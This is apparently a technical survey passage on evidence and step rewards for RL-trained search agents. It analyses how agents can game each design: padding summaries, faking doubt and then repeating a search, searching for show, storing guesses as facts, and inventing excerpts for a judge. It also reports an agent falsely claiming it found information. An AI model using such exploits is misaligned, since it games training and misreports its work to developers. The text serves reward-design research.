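An agent gets a novelty reward for any unfamiliar page, useful or not. Training questions for search agents usually come with a reference answer, so designers can instead reward evidence that bears on that answer. They measure the evidence's relevance in several ways, and an agent can exploit each one differently.

Suppose an agent is asked where the director of a certain prize-winning film was born. It needs one page that names the film, a second that names the director, and a third that gives her birthplace as Lyon.

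### The answer appears in the evidence

The simplest check is whether the evidence contains the reference answer, here the word "Lyon". *SIGHT* combines this check with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the agent's answer overlaps with the reference answer:

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{F1} + 0.1 \text{ if the agent searched} & \text{when F1} > 0 \\ 0.2 & \text{when F1} = 0 \text{ and the evidence contains the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

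Badly formatted output carries a further penalty of 0.5 or 1.

An agent can earn the 0.2 reward only if its answer is wrong, so an agent that is about to answer correctly gains nothing by collecting more evidence. The 0.1 reward for searching is easier to exploit, because an agent that already knows the answer earns 1 if it replies at once and 1.1 if it makes one pointless search first.

The "evidence" in this system is a summary that the agent writes after each search, so the agent can most easily earn the 0.2 by listing French cities in the summary. If its answer is right 40% of the time and its list includes the right city 70% of the time, the list adds 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.06 to the average reward, regardless of what the search returned.

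Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, checked the retrieved passages instead, which the agent can't edit. For correctly formatted rollouts, their reward is:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \lambda_f + \lambda_r & \text{if it is wrong but the passages contain the right answer} \\ \lambda_f & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

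Here $\lambda_f$ is a reward for correct formatting and $\lambda_r$ is the evidence reward, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. An agent could still earn $\lambda_r$ by searching for "largest cities in France". Short answers such as "12" may also appear in unrelated passages.

Both versions also give no reward for necessary evidence, such as the pages that name the film and the director, unless it mentions Lyon. This may be why the evidence reward in *SIGHT* helped so little on multi-step questions, which combine several facts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on single-fact questions from 40.75% to 42.45%, but on multi-step questions only from 33.23% to 33.44%.

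### The evidence makes the answer more likely

A finer measure is how much a search result raises the model's own probability of producing the reference answer $y^*$. If $H_t$ is everything in the rollout before the result $o_t$, the *information gain* is:

$$g_t = \log P(y^* \mid H_t, o_t) - \log P(y^* \mid H_t)$$

Under this reward, a search result scores well only if it moves the model towards the right answer, whereas the information gain in the previous section measured any change in the model's beliefs.

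Suppose the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.02 at first. The page naming the film leaves this unchanged, the page naming the director raises it to 0.10, and the birthplace page raises it to 0.90. The gains in natural log probability are 0, 1.61 and 2.20. The agent now gets some reward for the director's page because the model weakly associates her with Lyon. It still gets none for the film page, although it couldn't have found the director without that page.

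*SIGHT* uses this score to guide rollouts during training, not as a reward. If the gain is above 0.5, the software starts an extra rollout from that point, and if it is below 0, the software adds a hint telling the agent to work out what is missing. Information gain had mixed results as a reward for each search in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues described in the first section.

An agent might exploit such a reward by first lowering its own confidence in the answer. After finding the birthplace page, it could write several sentences doubting the page, which lower the probability of "Lyon" from 0.90 to 0.45. Repeating the search restores the probability to 0.90 and earns another 0.69. This works only if the designer scores changes caused by search results and ignores those caused by the agent's own writing. If the designer scored every change, the agent would lose 0.69 by writing the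 doubts and only regain it by repeating the search.

**Subtracting shortcuts.** A large gain doesn't show that the agent needed all the evidence. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a model that writes training questions for a search agent. The search agent itself gets only an outcome reward.

An earlier system, Dr. Zero, rewarded the question writer for questions that were difficult for the search agent. The writer was supposed to search for several linked passages and build a question that required them all. When Qian and colleagues reproduced Dr. Zero with two models, the writers ran no searches for 99.995% and 84.73% of the questions they labelled as multi-step. The answer was usually in the passage the writer started from.

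Dr. Free gives the writer a chain of linked passages and compares how likely the answer is with the full chain and with less evidence:

$$g = \ell(\text{full chain}) - \max_{b \in B} \ell(b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). The set $B$ contains the shortcuts: no evidence, the first passage alone, the results of one search, and each passage in the chain by itself. The reward is $3\tanh(g/3)$ when $g$ is positive and zero otherwise, so it can't exceed 3. The writer receives this reward only if its formatting is perfect and a suitable passage contains the answer. It also receives up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

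Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.1 with no evidence, 0.7 with the first passage alone and 0.8 with the full chain. If the full chain is compared only with no evidence, the gain is log 8, or about 2.08, and the reward is 1.8. If it is compared with the first passage, the gain and the reward are both about 0.13, because the rest of the chain makes the answer only slightly more probable.

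Search agents trained on the resulting questions averaged 37.5% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 34.3% when the writer was rewarded for difficulty instead. Leaving out one shortcut, by dropping the comparison with the first passage, lowered the average to 31.6%, close to the 30.6% with an untrained writer.

Because the set $B$ contains single passages but no pairs, a question that needs only two passages from a chain of three can still earn a high reward, unless one search happens to return both.

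### Facts that occur in successful rollouts

A designer can also estimate which facts matter by comparing rollouts. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* describes FactAgent, which can search, store a fact such as "director – born in – Lyon", or answer. The agent sees only the question, its stored facts and the latest search result, so it loses anything from earlier results that it didn't store.

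After six rollouts for a question, software groups facts with the same meaning. If fact group $C$ appears in $N$ rollouts, of which $S$ are correct, its estimated utility is:

$$V(C) = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \bar{R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average task reward of all six rollouts. The added constants stop the estimate from becoming extreme when few rollouts contain the fact. The potential adds up the utilities of the different fact groups in the agent's store:

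$$\Phi(s) = \tanh\Big(\sum_{C} V(C)\Big)$$

The agent earns the change in $\Phi$ whenever it stores a new fact. The search that found the fact gets 20% of this reward, and the action that stored it gets 80%.

Suppose three of the six rollouts are correct and only those three contain the birthplace. The birthplace then has a utility of 3.5/4 − 0.5 = 0.375. If it is the first useful fact in the store, the potential rises by about 0.36. The search receives 0.07 of this and the storing action receives 0.29. FactAgent halves these rewards and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantages, which in this group are +1 for every action in a correct rollout and −1 for every action in a wrong one.

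Paraphrasing a stored fact adds no reward, because both versions belong to the same group. Storing irrelevant facts can still increase the reward on a hard question. If all six rollouts fail, $\bar{R}$ is zero, and a fact that only one rollout stored has a utility of 0.5/2 = 0.25. Four such facts give a potential of about 0.76, although none of them helped. The outcome reward gives no signal when all six rollouts fail, so the model learns only to store more unique facts. If all six succeed, the same calculation gives a unique fact a utility of −0.25, which discourages storing it.

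The easiest way to exploit the reward is therefore to copy unrelated facts from each page when the question looks too hard. There was little sign of this on three benchmarks, where the agents stored an average of about 2.3 to 2.5 different fact groups on easy questions and 2.5 to 2.7 on hard ones.

FactAgent penalizes a repeated search by only 0.01. Its rule against answering with an empty store is easy to satisfy, because the reward includes no check that a stored fact came from the search results. An agent that knows the answer could store its own guess and then answer.

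According to its description, FactAgent's shaping preserves the best policy because it uses changes in a potential. As explained earlier, that guarantee requires the last step to return the potential to zero, subtracting what the agent has gained from it. FactAgent's last step doesn't do this. Answering adds no facts, so the agent keeps all its shaping reward, and two equally correct rollouts can receive different total rewards because they stored different facts.

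Adding the missing step wouldn't restore the guarantee because, as described earlier, FactAgent doesn't count later deductions against earlier actions when it assigns shaping rewards. The potential also depends on the other rollouts in the group. An appendix contains a proof about optimal policies, but it is about whether an agent can do as well with the fact store as with its full history, and it assumes that the store keeps everything relevant.

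### Sub-goals and newly covered documents

Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlow*, reward the intermediate discoveries directly. A larger language model lists the people, places or things that the agent has to identify on the way to the answer, and gives each sub-goal a weight $s_i$. The weights add up to 1, and the total reward is:

$$R = R_{\text{final}} + 0.3 \sum_{i \in \text{solved}} s_i$$

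If identifying the film has a weight of 0.4 and identifying the director 0.6, the agent earns 0.12 for the film and 0.18 for the director, so finding the film page now earns some credit. The agent also keeps these rewards when its final answer is correct, unlike the reward for wrong answers in *SIGHT*.

The table compares the three designs that add a fixed amount to the reward for the whole rollout. It assumes correct formatting and a formatting reward of 0.2 in the version from Jin and colleagues.

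| Rollout | Jin and colleagues | *SIGHT* | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all rewarded evidence found | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Correct, one useless search | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Wrong, all rewarded evidence found | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, one useless search | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the sub-goal reward gives a correct answer with evidence a higher reward than a correct guess. It also rewards the expected route more than a legitimate shorter one. For example, an agent that finds a page listing prize-winning directors by birthplace could answer correctly without naming the film, but it would lose 0.12 in reward.

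The agent can earn the sub-goal reward with the least effort by identifying the easy intermediate names and then guessing the answer. If the software counts a name as solved whenever the agent mentions it, listing several candidates would take even less effort.

A designer who has the reference documents can reward each search for covering more of them. Let $m_i$ be the best match so far between reference document $i$ and anything the agent has retrieved, and let $c_i$ be the best match in the new results. With $n$ reference documents, the reward for the search is:

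$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(c_i - m_i,\ 0) - \text{share of the new results already seen}$$

The first term falls to zero when a search adds nothing, and the second penalises repeated results. The penalty can outweigh the gain from a useful search. Suppose there are two reference documents, and a search raises the best match for one of them from 0.2 to 0.8. Averaged over both documents, the gain is 0.3. If one of the three results has appeared before, the penalty is 0.33, and the two terms sum to −0.03.

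An irrelevant search that returns three new pages carries no penalty. If matching depends on shared words, one of these pages might raise a best-match score from 0.10 to 0.14 by using similar vocabulary. The search then receives a reward of 0.02, more than the useful search did.

### A judge decides what is relevant

The measures above need a reference answer, a list of sub-goals or a set of reference documents. A question such as "Why did the factory close?" may have none of these. The designer can then ask another language model to judge the evidence that the agent submits:

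$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda J(q, E)$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for evidence $E$ on question $q$. A judge can recognise that a page about falling steel prices is relevant even if the page never mentions the factory. But the judge is given only what the agent submits, so the agent can leave out a page that contradicts its answer. If the agent types the excerpts itself, the easiest way to raise $J$ is to make up a convincing one. Requiring software to copy excerpts from the recorded search results would prevent this, but the agent could still make a misleading selection.

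### Do evidence rewards help?

The fairest test of an evidence reward is to train the same system with and without it. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, all reported by the teams that built the systems.

| System and test | With evidence reward | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SIGHT*, 3B model, seven benchmarks | 37.30 | 36.45 | 0.85 |
| InfoFlow, 7B model, seven benchmarks | 46.2 | 44.9 | 1.3 |
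| InfoFlow, 7B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 23.2 | 21.4 | 1.8 |
| FactAgent, 7B model, seven benchmarks | 51.2 | 40.5 | 10.7 |

BrowseComp-Plus has 830 hard questions that require long searches, so a difference of 1.8 points is about 15 questions, which could easily be due to chance. Other parts of InfoFlow mattered much more. Before reinforcement learning, the agent and a helper model that summarised search results learned from about 3,450 successful rollouts that another model had checked. Without this preparation, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 10.2%.

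Jin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from rewarding retrieved passages that contained the answer. With a 7B model, larger rewards lowered final accuracy and had little effect on how training progressed. They concluded that the outcome reward already encourages good queries, because an agent that finds the right passage is more likely to answer correctly.

Another of their experiments supports this. Agents learned to stop searching when the search engine returned random text, and searched often when the engine was weak but working. An outcome reward can evidently teach an agent something about whether searching is worthwhile, without a separate measure of relevance.

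### Why the results differ

FactAgent is the clear exception, partly because its task is harder to learn from outcomes alone. An ordinary search agent can still see its earlier results, but FactAgent has to learn to store facts before they disappear. During training, the share of relevant facts in its store rose by nearly 40% relative to its starting value with the evidence reward, but showed no clear upward trend with only an outcome reward.

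So part of the 10.7-point gain comes from fixing a problem that FactAgent's own design creates. Its outcome-only version scored 40.5%, below the 43.2% scored by Search-R1, the outcome-only baseline from the first section, which keeps its full history. The full FactAgent beat Search-R1 by 8.0 points and the strongest competing system by 3.2.

The same pattern appears with formatting rewards. In the study by Jin and colleagues, a 3B base model that had not been trained to follow instructions improved from 30.3% to 38.9% with a formatting reward under one training method. The instruction-trained version improved only from 32.5% to 33.4%. An extra reward seems to help most when the agent lacks a skill it needs before the outcome reward can teach it much, and it can distract an agent that already has that skill.

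**Credit for individual actions.** SIGHT and InfoFlow add their rewards to the total for a rollout, so basic GRPO spreads them over both useful and useless actions. FactAgent rewards the specific search and storage actions that produced a fact. FactAgent's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 45.4% when none of this reward went to the search.

The training method could also explain why the evidence reward did so little in some of the experiments by Jin and colleagues. They tested different reward sizes with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward still to come. That prediction can rise when a search finds a good page, so the search gets extra credit even when only the outcome is rewarded, and an explicit evidence reward has less to add. This explanation is plausible but untested, since no comparison here keeps the same evidence reward and changes only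 the training method.

FactAgent's advantage over the outcome-only version depends on the weight of its evidence reward. Accuracy was 47.8% at a weight of 0.3, 51.2% at 0.5 and 45.2% at 0.7. Its designers chose 0.5 using the same benchmarks they report results on, and the outcome-only version has no such weight to tune. Some of the advantage may also come from variation between runs, since training directly from the starting model occasionally collapsed and produced garbled output.

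FactAgent and InfoFlow are nearly tied on the same seven benchmarks, scoring 46.0% and 46.2% when each benchmark counts equally, as in InfoFlow's average. FactAgent's own average is 51.2% because it gives more weight to benchmarks with more questions.

Counting each benchmark equally also makes outcome rewards look stronger. Jin and colleagues' best 7B agent trained on outcomes alone averaged 43.1%, about 3 points below FactAgent. The comparison is rough because they used a different training method and started from the base version of the model, but it suggests that a well-trained outcome-only agent can recover much of the gain attributed to FactAgent's evidence reward.

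Zhao and colleagues ran about 100 experiments and found that the choice of search environment affected final accuracy more than the method of assigning credit or the training settings did. Their experiments used local document collections, not live web search, and did not cover every method.

The quality of the collection also limits what an evidence reward can do. If the collection lacks the page about the director's birthplace, no query can find it. An agent that correctly guesses "Lyon" still gets full credit in the designs of Jin and colleagues and *SIGHT*, because their evidence rewards apply only to wrong answers. The sub-goal reward gives slightly more credit to an agent that has found the film and the director, but adding the missing page would let the agent learn to find the answer.

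## When do agents earn evidence rewards without using the evidence?

Even if the agent finds the page with the director's birthplace, its answer may come from somewhere else. An agent that already believes she was born in Lyon can search, receive the page, cite it and answer "Lyon" without the page affecting its answer. An agent that learned the birthplace from the page would leave the same record. Software can check that a search ran, that a document came back and that a citation points to it, but these checks don't show whether the answer depended on the document.

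An *unsupported* citation points to a page that doesn't back up the claim, which a reader can discover by opening the page. A citation can also be *decorative*, meaning that the page backs up the claim but the agent didn't rely on it. Decorative citations do little harm while the agent's memory is right, but an agent that doesn't rely on its pages may not notice when they contradict what it remembers.

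### Tool-call hacking

Ma, Huang and colleagues (*PoU*, 2025) introduced the term *tool-call hacking* for agents that raise their reward by making tool calls that look correct, without genuinely using the results. PoU stands for Proof-of-Use, the remedy they propose.

Their main example is DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent trained on the live web with one reward for correct formatting and another for the answer. Neither reward is for searching, but a method like basic GRPO reinforces the pointless searches in a successful rollout along with the useful ones. "Hacking" is a slightly strong word for this, since a pointless search earns nothing by itself and persists because neither reward penalizes it.

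DeepResearcher could search the web or open a page in a browser. Ma and colleagues trained another version, DeepResearcher+, with a third tool that searches a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. They counted tool calls on 1,000 questions from seven test sets.

| Agent | Web search | Knowledge graph | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 88.4% | – | 11.6% |
| DeepResearcher+ | 94.6% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
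| PoU agent | 51.8% | 27.5% | 20.7% |

Having more tools made the agent's behaviour less varied. Ma and colleagues think this happens gradually during training. Once one tool starts to earn reward reliably, the agent calls it more and stops calling the others before it learns what they are good for.

These counts show that the agent used its tools narrowly, which doesn't prove reward hacking. A web search returns short extracts, and if one contains the answer, the agent doesn't need to open the page. An agent could read every result carefully while making 95% of its calls to web search, or ignore every result while spreading its calls evenly over three tools.

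In a second, more direct test of the problem, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher falsely wrote that it had found the information, then moved on to its next check. The PoU agent wrote that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool. Ma and colleagues published only one step from each agent. They say the contrast holds across questions and steps but don't give a rate.

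### How Proof-of-Use works

The PoU agent is a 7B model that first learned from rollouts written by GPT-5, a much stronger model. It then trained with GRPO on three rewards:

1. After each tool call, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and list the documents it is relying on. A valid statement earns 1 and an invalid one loses 1, averaged over the rollout. The documents must exist, a "yes" must come with at least one document, and a "no" must come with none.
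2. The software picks one of these valid statements and changes the evidence behind it. If the agent said "yes", off-topic text replaces the documents it cited. If it said "no", an invented passage that looks relevant replaces one of the results. The agent earns a reward if its judgment moves in the right direction.
3. A separate language model judges whether the answer can reasonably be derived from the cited evidence, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The software averages this with the answer's F1 score.

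For the second reward, let $q$ be the agent's probability of answering "yes" with the real documents and $q'$ its probability with the changed ones. The reward is $q - q'$ after a "yes" and $q' - q$ after a "no". Suppose the agent is 90% likely to call the birthplace page helpful, and does so. If this probability falls to 20% when a page about cheese replaces the birthplace page, the reward is 0.7. If it falls only to 85%, the agent's answer hardly depended on the page, and the reward is 0.05.

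For a correctly formatted rollout, the total is:

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{change}} + \frac{R_{\text{support}} + \text{F1}}{2}\right)$$

A badly formatted rollout gets −1. A correct answer contributes at most 1/6 to the total, but it may count for more as training goes on. Once nearly every rollout has valid citations, $R_{\text{cite}}$ is the same throughout a group and GRPO subtracts it, so support and correctness have more influence.

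Unlike Search-R1, PoU also trains the model on the retrieved passages that the agent cited, to encourage the model to connect its reasoning to them.

### Did the remedy work?

Ma and colleagues tested the agents on 512 questions each from HotpotQA and 2Wiki, whose questions require several facts, and on two biomedical benchmarks with a biomedical search tool that was new to the agents. The first two rows below give the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct, and the other two give the reported biomedical scores.

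| Benchmark | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ | PoU agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | – | 65.4 |
| 2Wiki | 66.6 | – | 76.8 |
| BioASQ | 38.9 | 37.1 | 45.6 |
| PQArefEval | 42.1 | 42.4 | 48.7 |

The HotpotQA gain amounts to about six questions and could easily be chance. The gain on 2Wiki is much larger, but 2Wiki's questions were built partly from Wikidata, which is also a source for the PoU agent's knowledge graph tool. The original DeepResearcher didn't have that tool.

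The biomedical tests include DeepResearcher+, which did have it, and the PoU agent still leads by 8.5 and 6.3 points. But the two agents differ in more than their rewards. The PoU agent had also learned from GPT-5's rollouts, which might account for some of its accuracy and for its more even use of tools.

The ablations, which remove or change one reward at a time, are better evidence about the rewards. Without the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and then collapsed. Changing the evidence at two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score, but Ma and colleagues kept to one because two took more computation. The ablations show that these rewards help the agent learn, but they don't measure how often its answers depend on the evidence.

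### What an agent could still fake

The evidence replacement tests only the agent's "yes" or "no" verdict, not whether its answer would have changed. An agent could earn the full reward for its judgments by learning to recognise whether a passage is on topic and reporting this honestly, and then answer from memory.

The judge can check that "Lyon" follows from the birthplace page, but not whether the agent got the answer there. An agent that could already answer the question and then searched for a matching page would get the same score. The judge may also be wrong or open to manipulation, which a later section covers.

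Applying the formula to hypothetical rollouts reveals an easier way to game the reward. The table is based on the assumption that changing the evidence always moves the agent's judgment by 0.7 in the right direction.

| Rollout | Citation | Changed evidence | Support | F1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns "Lyon" from a page and cites it | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Already knows "Lyon", finds a page to cite | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
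| Runs an irrelevant search, calls it unhelpful, answers "Lyon" from memory | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Cites a misleading page and answers wrongly | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Answers "Lyon" from memory at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

An agent that already knows the answer can raise its reward from 0.17 to 0.73 by running a useless search and truthfully reporting that it was useless. The reward therefore encourages searches made only for show, which it was meant to prevent. A wrong answer with a citation also earns far more than a correct answer given immediately.

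The invented passages create a different risk, which is that the agent might become too willing to accept anything that looks relevant. After a "no", it gets more reward if a plausible passage would have changed its mind, even if the passage is false.

### Testing the answer instead of the verdict

A more direct test replaces the evidence and checks whether the agent still gets the answer right. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran this test in *MedAgent-R1* on agents that answer medical questions. Each agent searches, writes a summary of numbered claims with citations, and then answers. When the researchers replaced the search results with documents from unrelated questions, an agent trained with an outcome reward alone lost only about 5 points of accuracy, so it evidently answered most questions from memory.

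Training on the outcome reward also made the agent's citations worse. Before reinforcement learning, 16.5% of the claims in its summaries either had no citation or cited a document that didn't support them. After training, that share was 31.8%, although accuracy had risen from 69.6% to 74.6%.

Chen and colleagues then made the reward for a correct answer conditional on the evidence:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\, r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{faith}} - 0.1\min\left(\frac{T}{8},\, 1\right)$$

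Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that returned relevant results, and $T$ is the number of searches. A separate model estimates the probability that each claim follows from a document it cites. If every probability is above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is their average. If any is 0.7 or lower, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5 and a correct answer earns nothing.

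Suppose an agent answers correctly after three relevant searches. It earns about 1.61 if its claims have an average score of 0.9, but about −0.09 if one claim fails. The answer counts only when the evidence is good, so the designers have deliberately changed which policy is best. The method for diverse mathematics answers in an earlier section did the reverse, rewarding diversity only when the answer was correct.

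With the gate, the share of bad claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. With the other rewards but no gate, the share of bad claims was 12.8%. Chen and colleagues measured these rates with a different language model from the one in the reward, and physicians who checked 300 claims found a similar gap between the two agents.

An agent could pass the gate by making only safe, trivial claims or by copying its sources, but there was little sign of either. After reinforcement learning, the summaries covered more of the points that physicians considered important, and their wording overlapped only slightly more with the sources.

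The gated agent lost 17 points of accuracy when given unrelated documents, so its answers depended more on the evidence. The exact sizes of these drops are less certain. Chen and colleagues say the test covered 800 questions, but the normal accuracy they list for one agent equals its average over the full benchmarks, which contain thousands of questions.

A large drop is also only partly good news, because an agent whose documents are all irrelevant should recognize this, search again, or fall back on its prior knowledge. An agent that loses 17 points relies on its evidence even when it shouldn't. Chen and colleagues say their reward can enforce only that claims match the evidence, not that the evidence influenced the decision.

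### Citations that follow the words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether agents attach citations after the fact. They gave a model five passages and a question, and told it to end each sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four words from one of its sentences, pasted them at the end of a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again.

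In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, and cited an article about Ledger. When the words "Heath Ledger plays the" were added to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

The test compared one 7B model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often a citation moved to the altered passage. The first three question sets use Wikipedia passages, and the fourth uses other web pages.

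| Model | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was clearly better than the starting model. R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements.

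Khan and Bhuyan point out that a citation may move for a more innocent reason. The altered passage contains some of the sentence's words, so a model might cite it because the instructions say to use the passages. They didn't check cases by hand to see how often this happened. Citations that stayed put don't prove that the model used the passage, because it could have answered from memory and then cited the passage closest in meaning, which this test wouldn't detect.

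They suggest penalising an agent during training whenever its citation follows the pasted words. This would discourage the crudest matching, but if the words always appear at the end of a passage, as they did in the experiment, the agent might learn to ignore the ends of passages.

Their results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that an outcome reward made citations much worse. In the medical tests, Search-R1 also had more bad claims than its starting model with ordinary retrieval, 25.2% against 17.7%, though it had never trained on medical questions. The two experiments measure different things:

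- Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages, so their agents couldn't search badly or skip a search. Their test would miss any damage that arises while the agent is searching.
- They also discarded answers that lacked the required citations, whereas Chen and colleagues counted every uncited claim as a bad one. The models in the medical tests cited between 72% and 98% of their claims, so missing citations could explain a good part of the higher rates.

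Unsupported citations can also have causes other than the reward. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes a small research agent that saw only part of each source. Showing it more of each source raised the share of cited claims that were supported from 0.45 to 0.58. When the agent was given the correct sources, the same change raised the share from 0.37 to 0.58. An agent that has read only the opening of a page may guess at the rest, and a heavier penalty for bad citations wouldn't give it access to the missing text.

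### Searches that change nothing

Most tool calls may leave an agent's answer unchanged. In an experiment described in *ToolGate* (2026), agents answering multiple-choice questions about images had to choose an answer just before and just after each tool call. The answer stayed the same after 78.3% of calls. It went from wrong to right after 11.8% and from right to wrong after 9.9%, so the average call raised immediate accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

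*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other agents that work with images. The agents made most of their tool calls on questions that a model without tools already answered correctly. Even when a judge considered the tool's output informative, the agent often didn't need it to answer correctly.

A call that leaves the answer unchanged can still be useful. The earlier agent that was 70% sure of Lyon had good reason to read the page that settled the question, even though the page would leave its answer unchanged 70% of the time. A call can also be an essential first step, like finding the name of a film before looking for its director. An unchanged answer after one call is therefore a weak sign of hacking. A much stronger sign is that the agent gives the same answer after someone replaces all its evidence.

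### Copying the user's query

An agent can also earn a retrieval reward without contributing anything to the search. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4B model to rewrite users' queries before they reach a search engine. The reward was based on NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. When the team reproduced earlier rewriting systems, those systems tended to return the user's query unchanged.

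Copying the original queries is safe because they already work well. On HotpotQA they scored 0.663, while rewrites by the same 4B model before training scored 0.637. According to Wang and colleagues, many search engines were also trained on these benchmarks, so even a sensible rewording can lower the score. One earlier system's prompt further encouraged copying by telling the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one.

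They tried a prompt that encouraged changes, and then added a small penalty for returning an exact copy.

| Training set-up | Queries changed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt that encourages changes | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.02 for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The new prompt produced nearly all of the improvement. The penalty eliminated most of the remaining copies but didn't improve retrieval, perhaps because some of those queries were already as good as they could be.

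Wang and colleagues describe the copying as reward hacking, but the term doesn't fit well. The reward measures whether a query finds relevant documents, and a copied query does. Copying also wasn't the best way to earn the reward, since the model that copied less scored higher. The model that copied more had settled on a safe option before it learned to do better.

Rewarding only improvement over the original query would have no effect in GRPO, because this subtracts the original query's score from every attempt's reward, and GRPO cancels any amount that all attempts lose equally. A penalty for copying does have an effect, because it lowers the reward for copies but not for rewrites in the same group. When both retrieve equally well, the penalty is the only difference in their rewards, so the model learns to change queries that were fine. It can also avoid the penalty by adding a comma, since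 only exact copies count.

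## What do fixed costs and bonuses per step teach an agent?

A penalty for copying a query applies to one kind of action. Many designers instead apply a fixed penalty to every step or tool call, regardless of what the agent gained from it. This penalty can change which outcome the agent aims for, as well as how quickly it gets there.

Suppose an agent can leave a corridor by two exits. The bad exit is one step away and has a reward of −1. The good exit is five steps away and has a reward of +1. If each step carries a charge of $c$, the totals are:

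$$\text{bad exit: } -1 - c \qquad\qquad \text{good exit: } 1 - 5c$$

The two exits are worth the same at a charge of $c = 0.5$. At 0.1, the good exit is better, at 0.5 against −1.1 for the bad exit. At 0.6, the good exit is worth −2 and the bad exit −1.6, so a charge the designer meant only to get the agent to the good exit sooner makes failing as fast as possible its best option.

A charge of 0.5 is very large, but a search agent can have the same problem at much smaller charges, because a wrong answer usually earns 0 instead of −1 and searching doesn't guarantee a right answer. If an immediate guess always fails and five steps of work succeed with probability $p$, guessing is better whenever the charge $c$ exceeds $p/4$. This threshold is 0.2 for a trained agent that succeeds 80% of the time and 0.025 for an untrained agent that succeeds 10% of the time.

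A penalty of 0.05 per step can therefore do harm early in training, even though it is harmless by the end. The agent may learn to guess before it learns to search well, and then it never finds out how much reward good searching would earn. A designer can reduce this risk by adding the penalty only after the agent has learned to search.

If 0.05 is the right penalty for a step and the question can't be answered, giving up quickly is the best the agent can do.

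### Charges that multiply the reward

A designer can instead multiply the reward for success by a factor such as 0.9 for each step, and give failure a reward of zero. The good exit is then worth $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. Even with a factor of 0.5 it is worth about 0.03, which is more than the reward for failure, so the agent never does better by failing quickly.

Ordinary discounting also prevents this, but if failure has a negative reward, discounting gives an agent that is bound to fail a reason to put failure off. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten.

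Subtracting a fixed charge per search and multiplying the reward by a fixed factor per search can favour the same number of searches on a typical question but different numbers on a harder one. In the earlier ten-search example, three searches were optimal with a charge of 0.04 per search, and they are also optimal if the reward for a correct answer is multiplied by 0.95 per search. On a harder question where every accuracy is a tenth as high, accuracy rises from 0.040 with no searches to 0.082 with three. The first search gains 0.025, less than the charge of 0.04, so an agent under the subtracted charge answers at once. Under the multiplier, three searches are still optimal, because dividing every accuracy by ten doesn't change which number of searches gives the highest expected reward.

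Those three searches use resources worth 0.12 to raise accuracy by 0.042. The multiplier reduces the reward only when the agent succeeds, so a search lowers the expected reward very little when success is unlikely and not at all when failure is certain. An agent therefore has no reason to stop before its limit on a question it cannot answer.

Whether to subtract a penalty from the reward or apply a multiplier to it depends on which problem worries the designer more. Subtraction can correctly represent a fixed cost such as an API fee, but it encourages an agent that hasn't learned the task to give up. A multiplier keeps a struggling agent searching, but it penalizes long failures too little.

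### Rewards for carrying on

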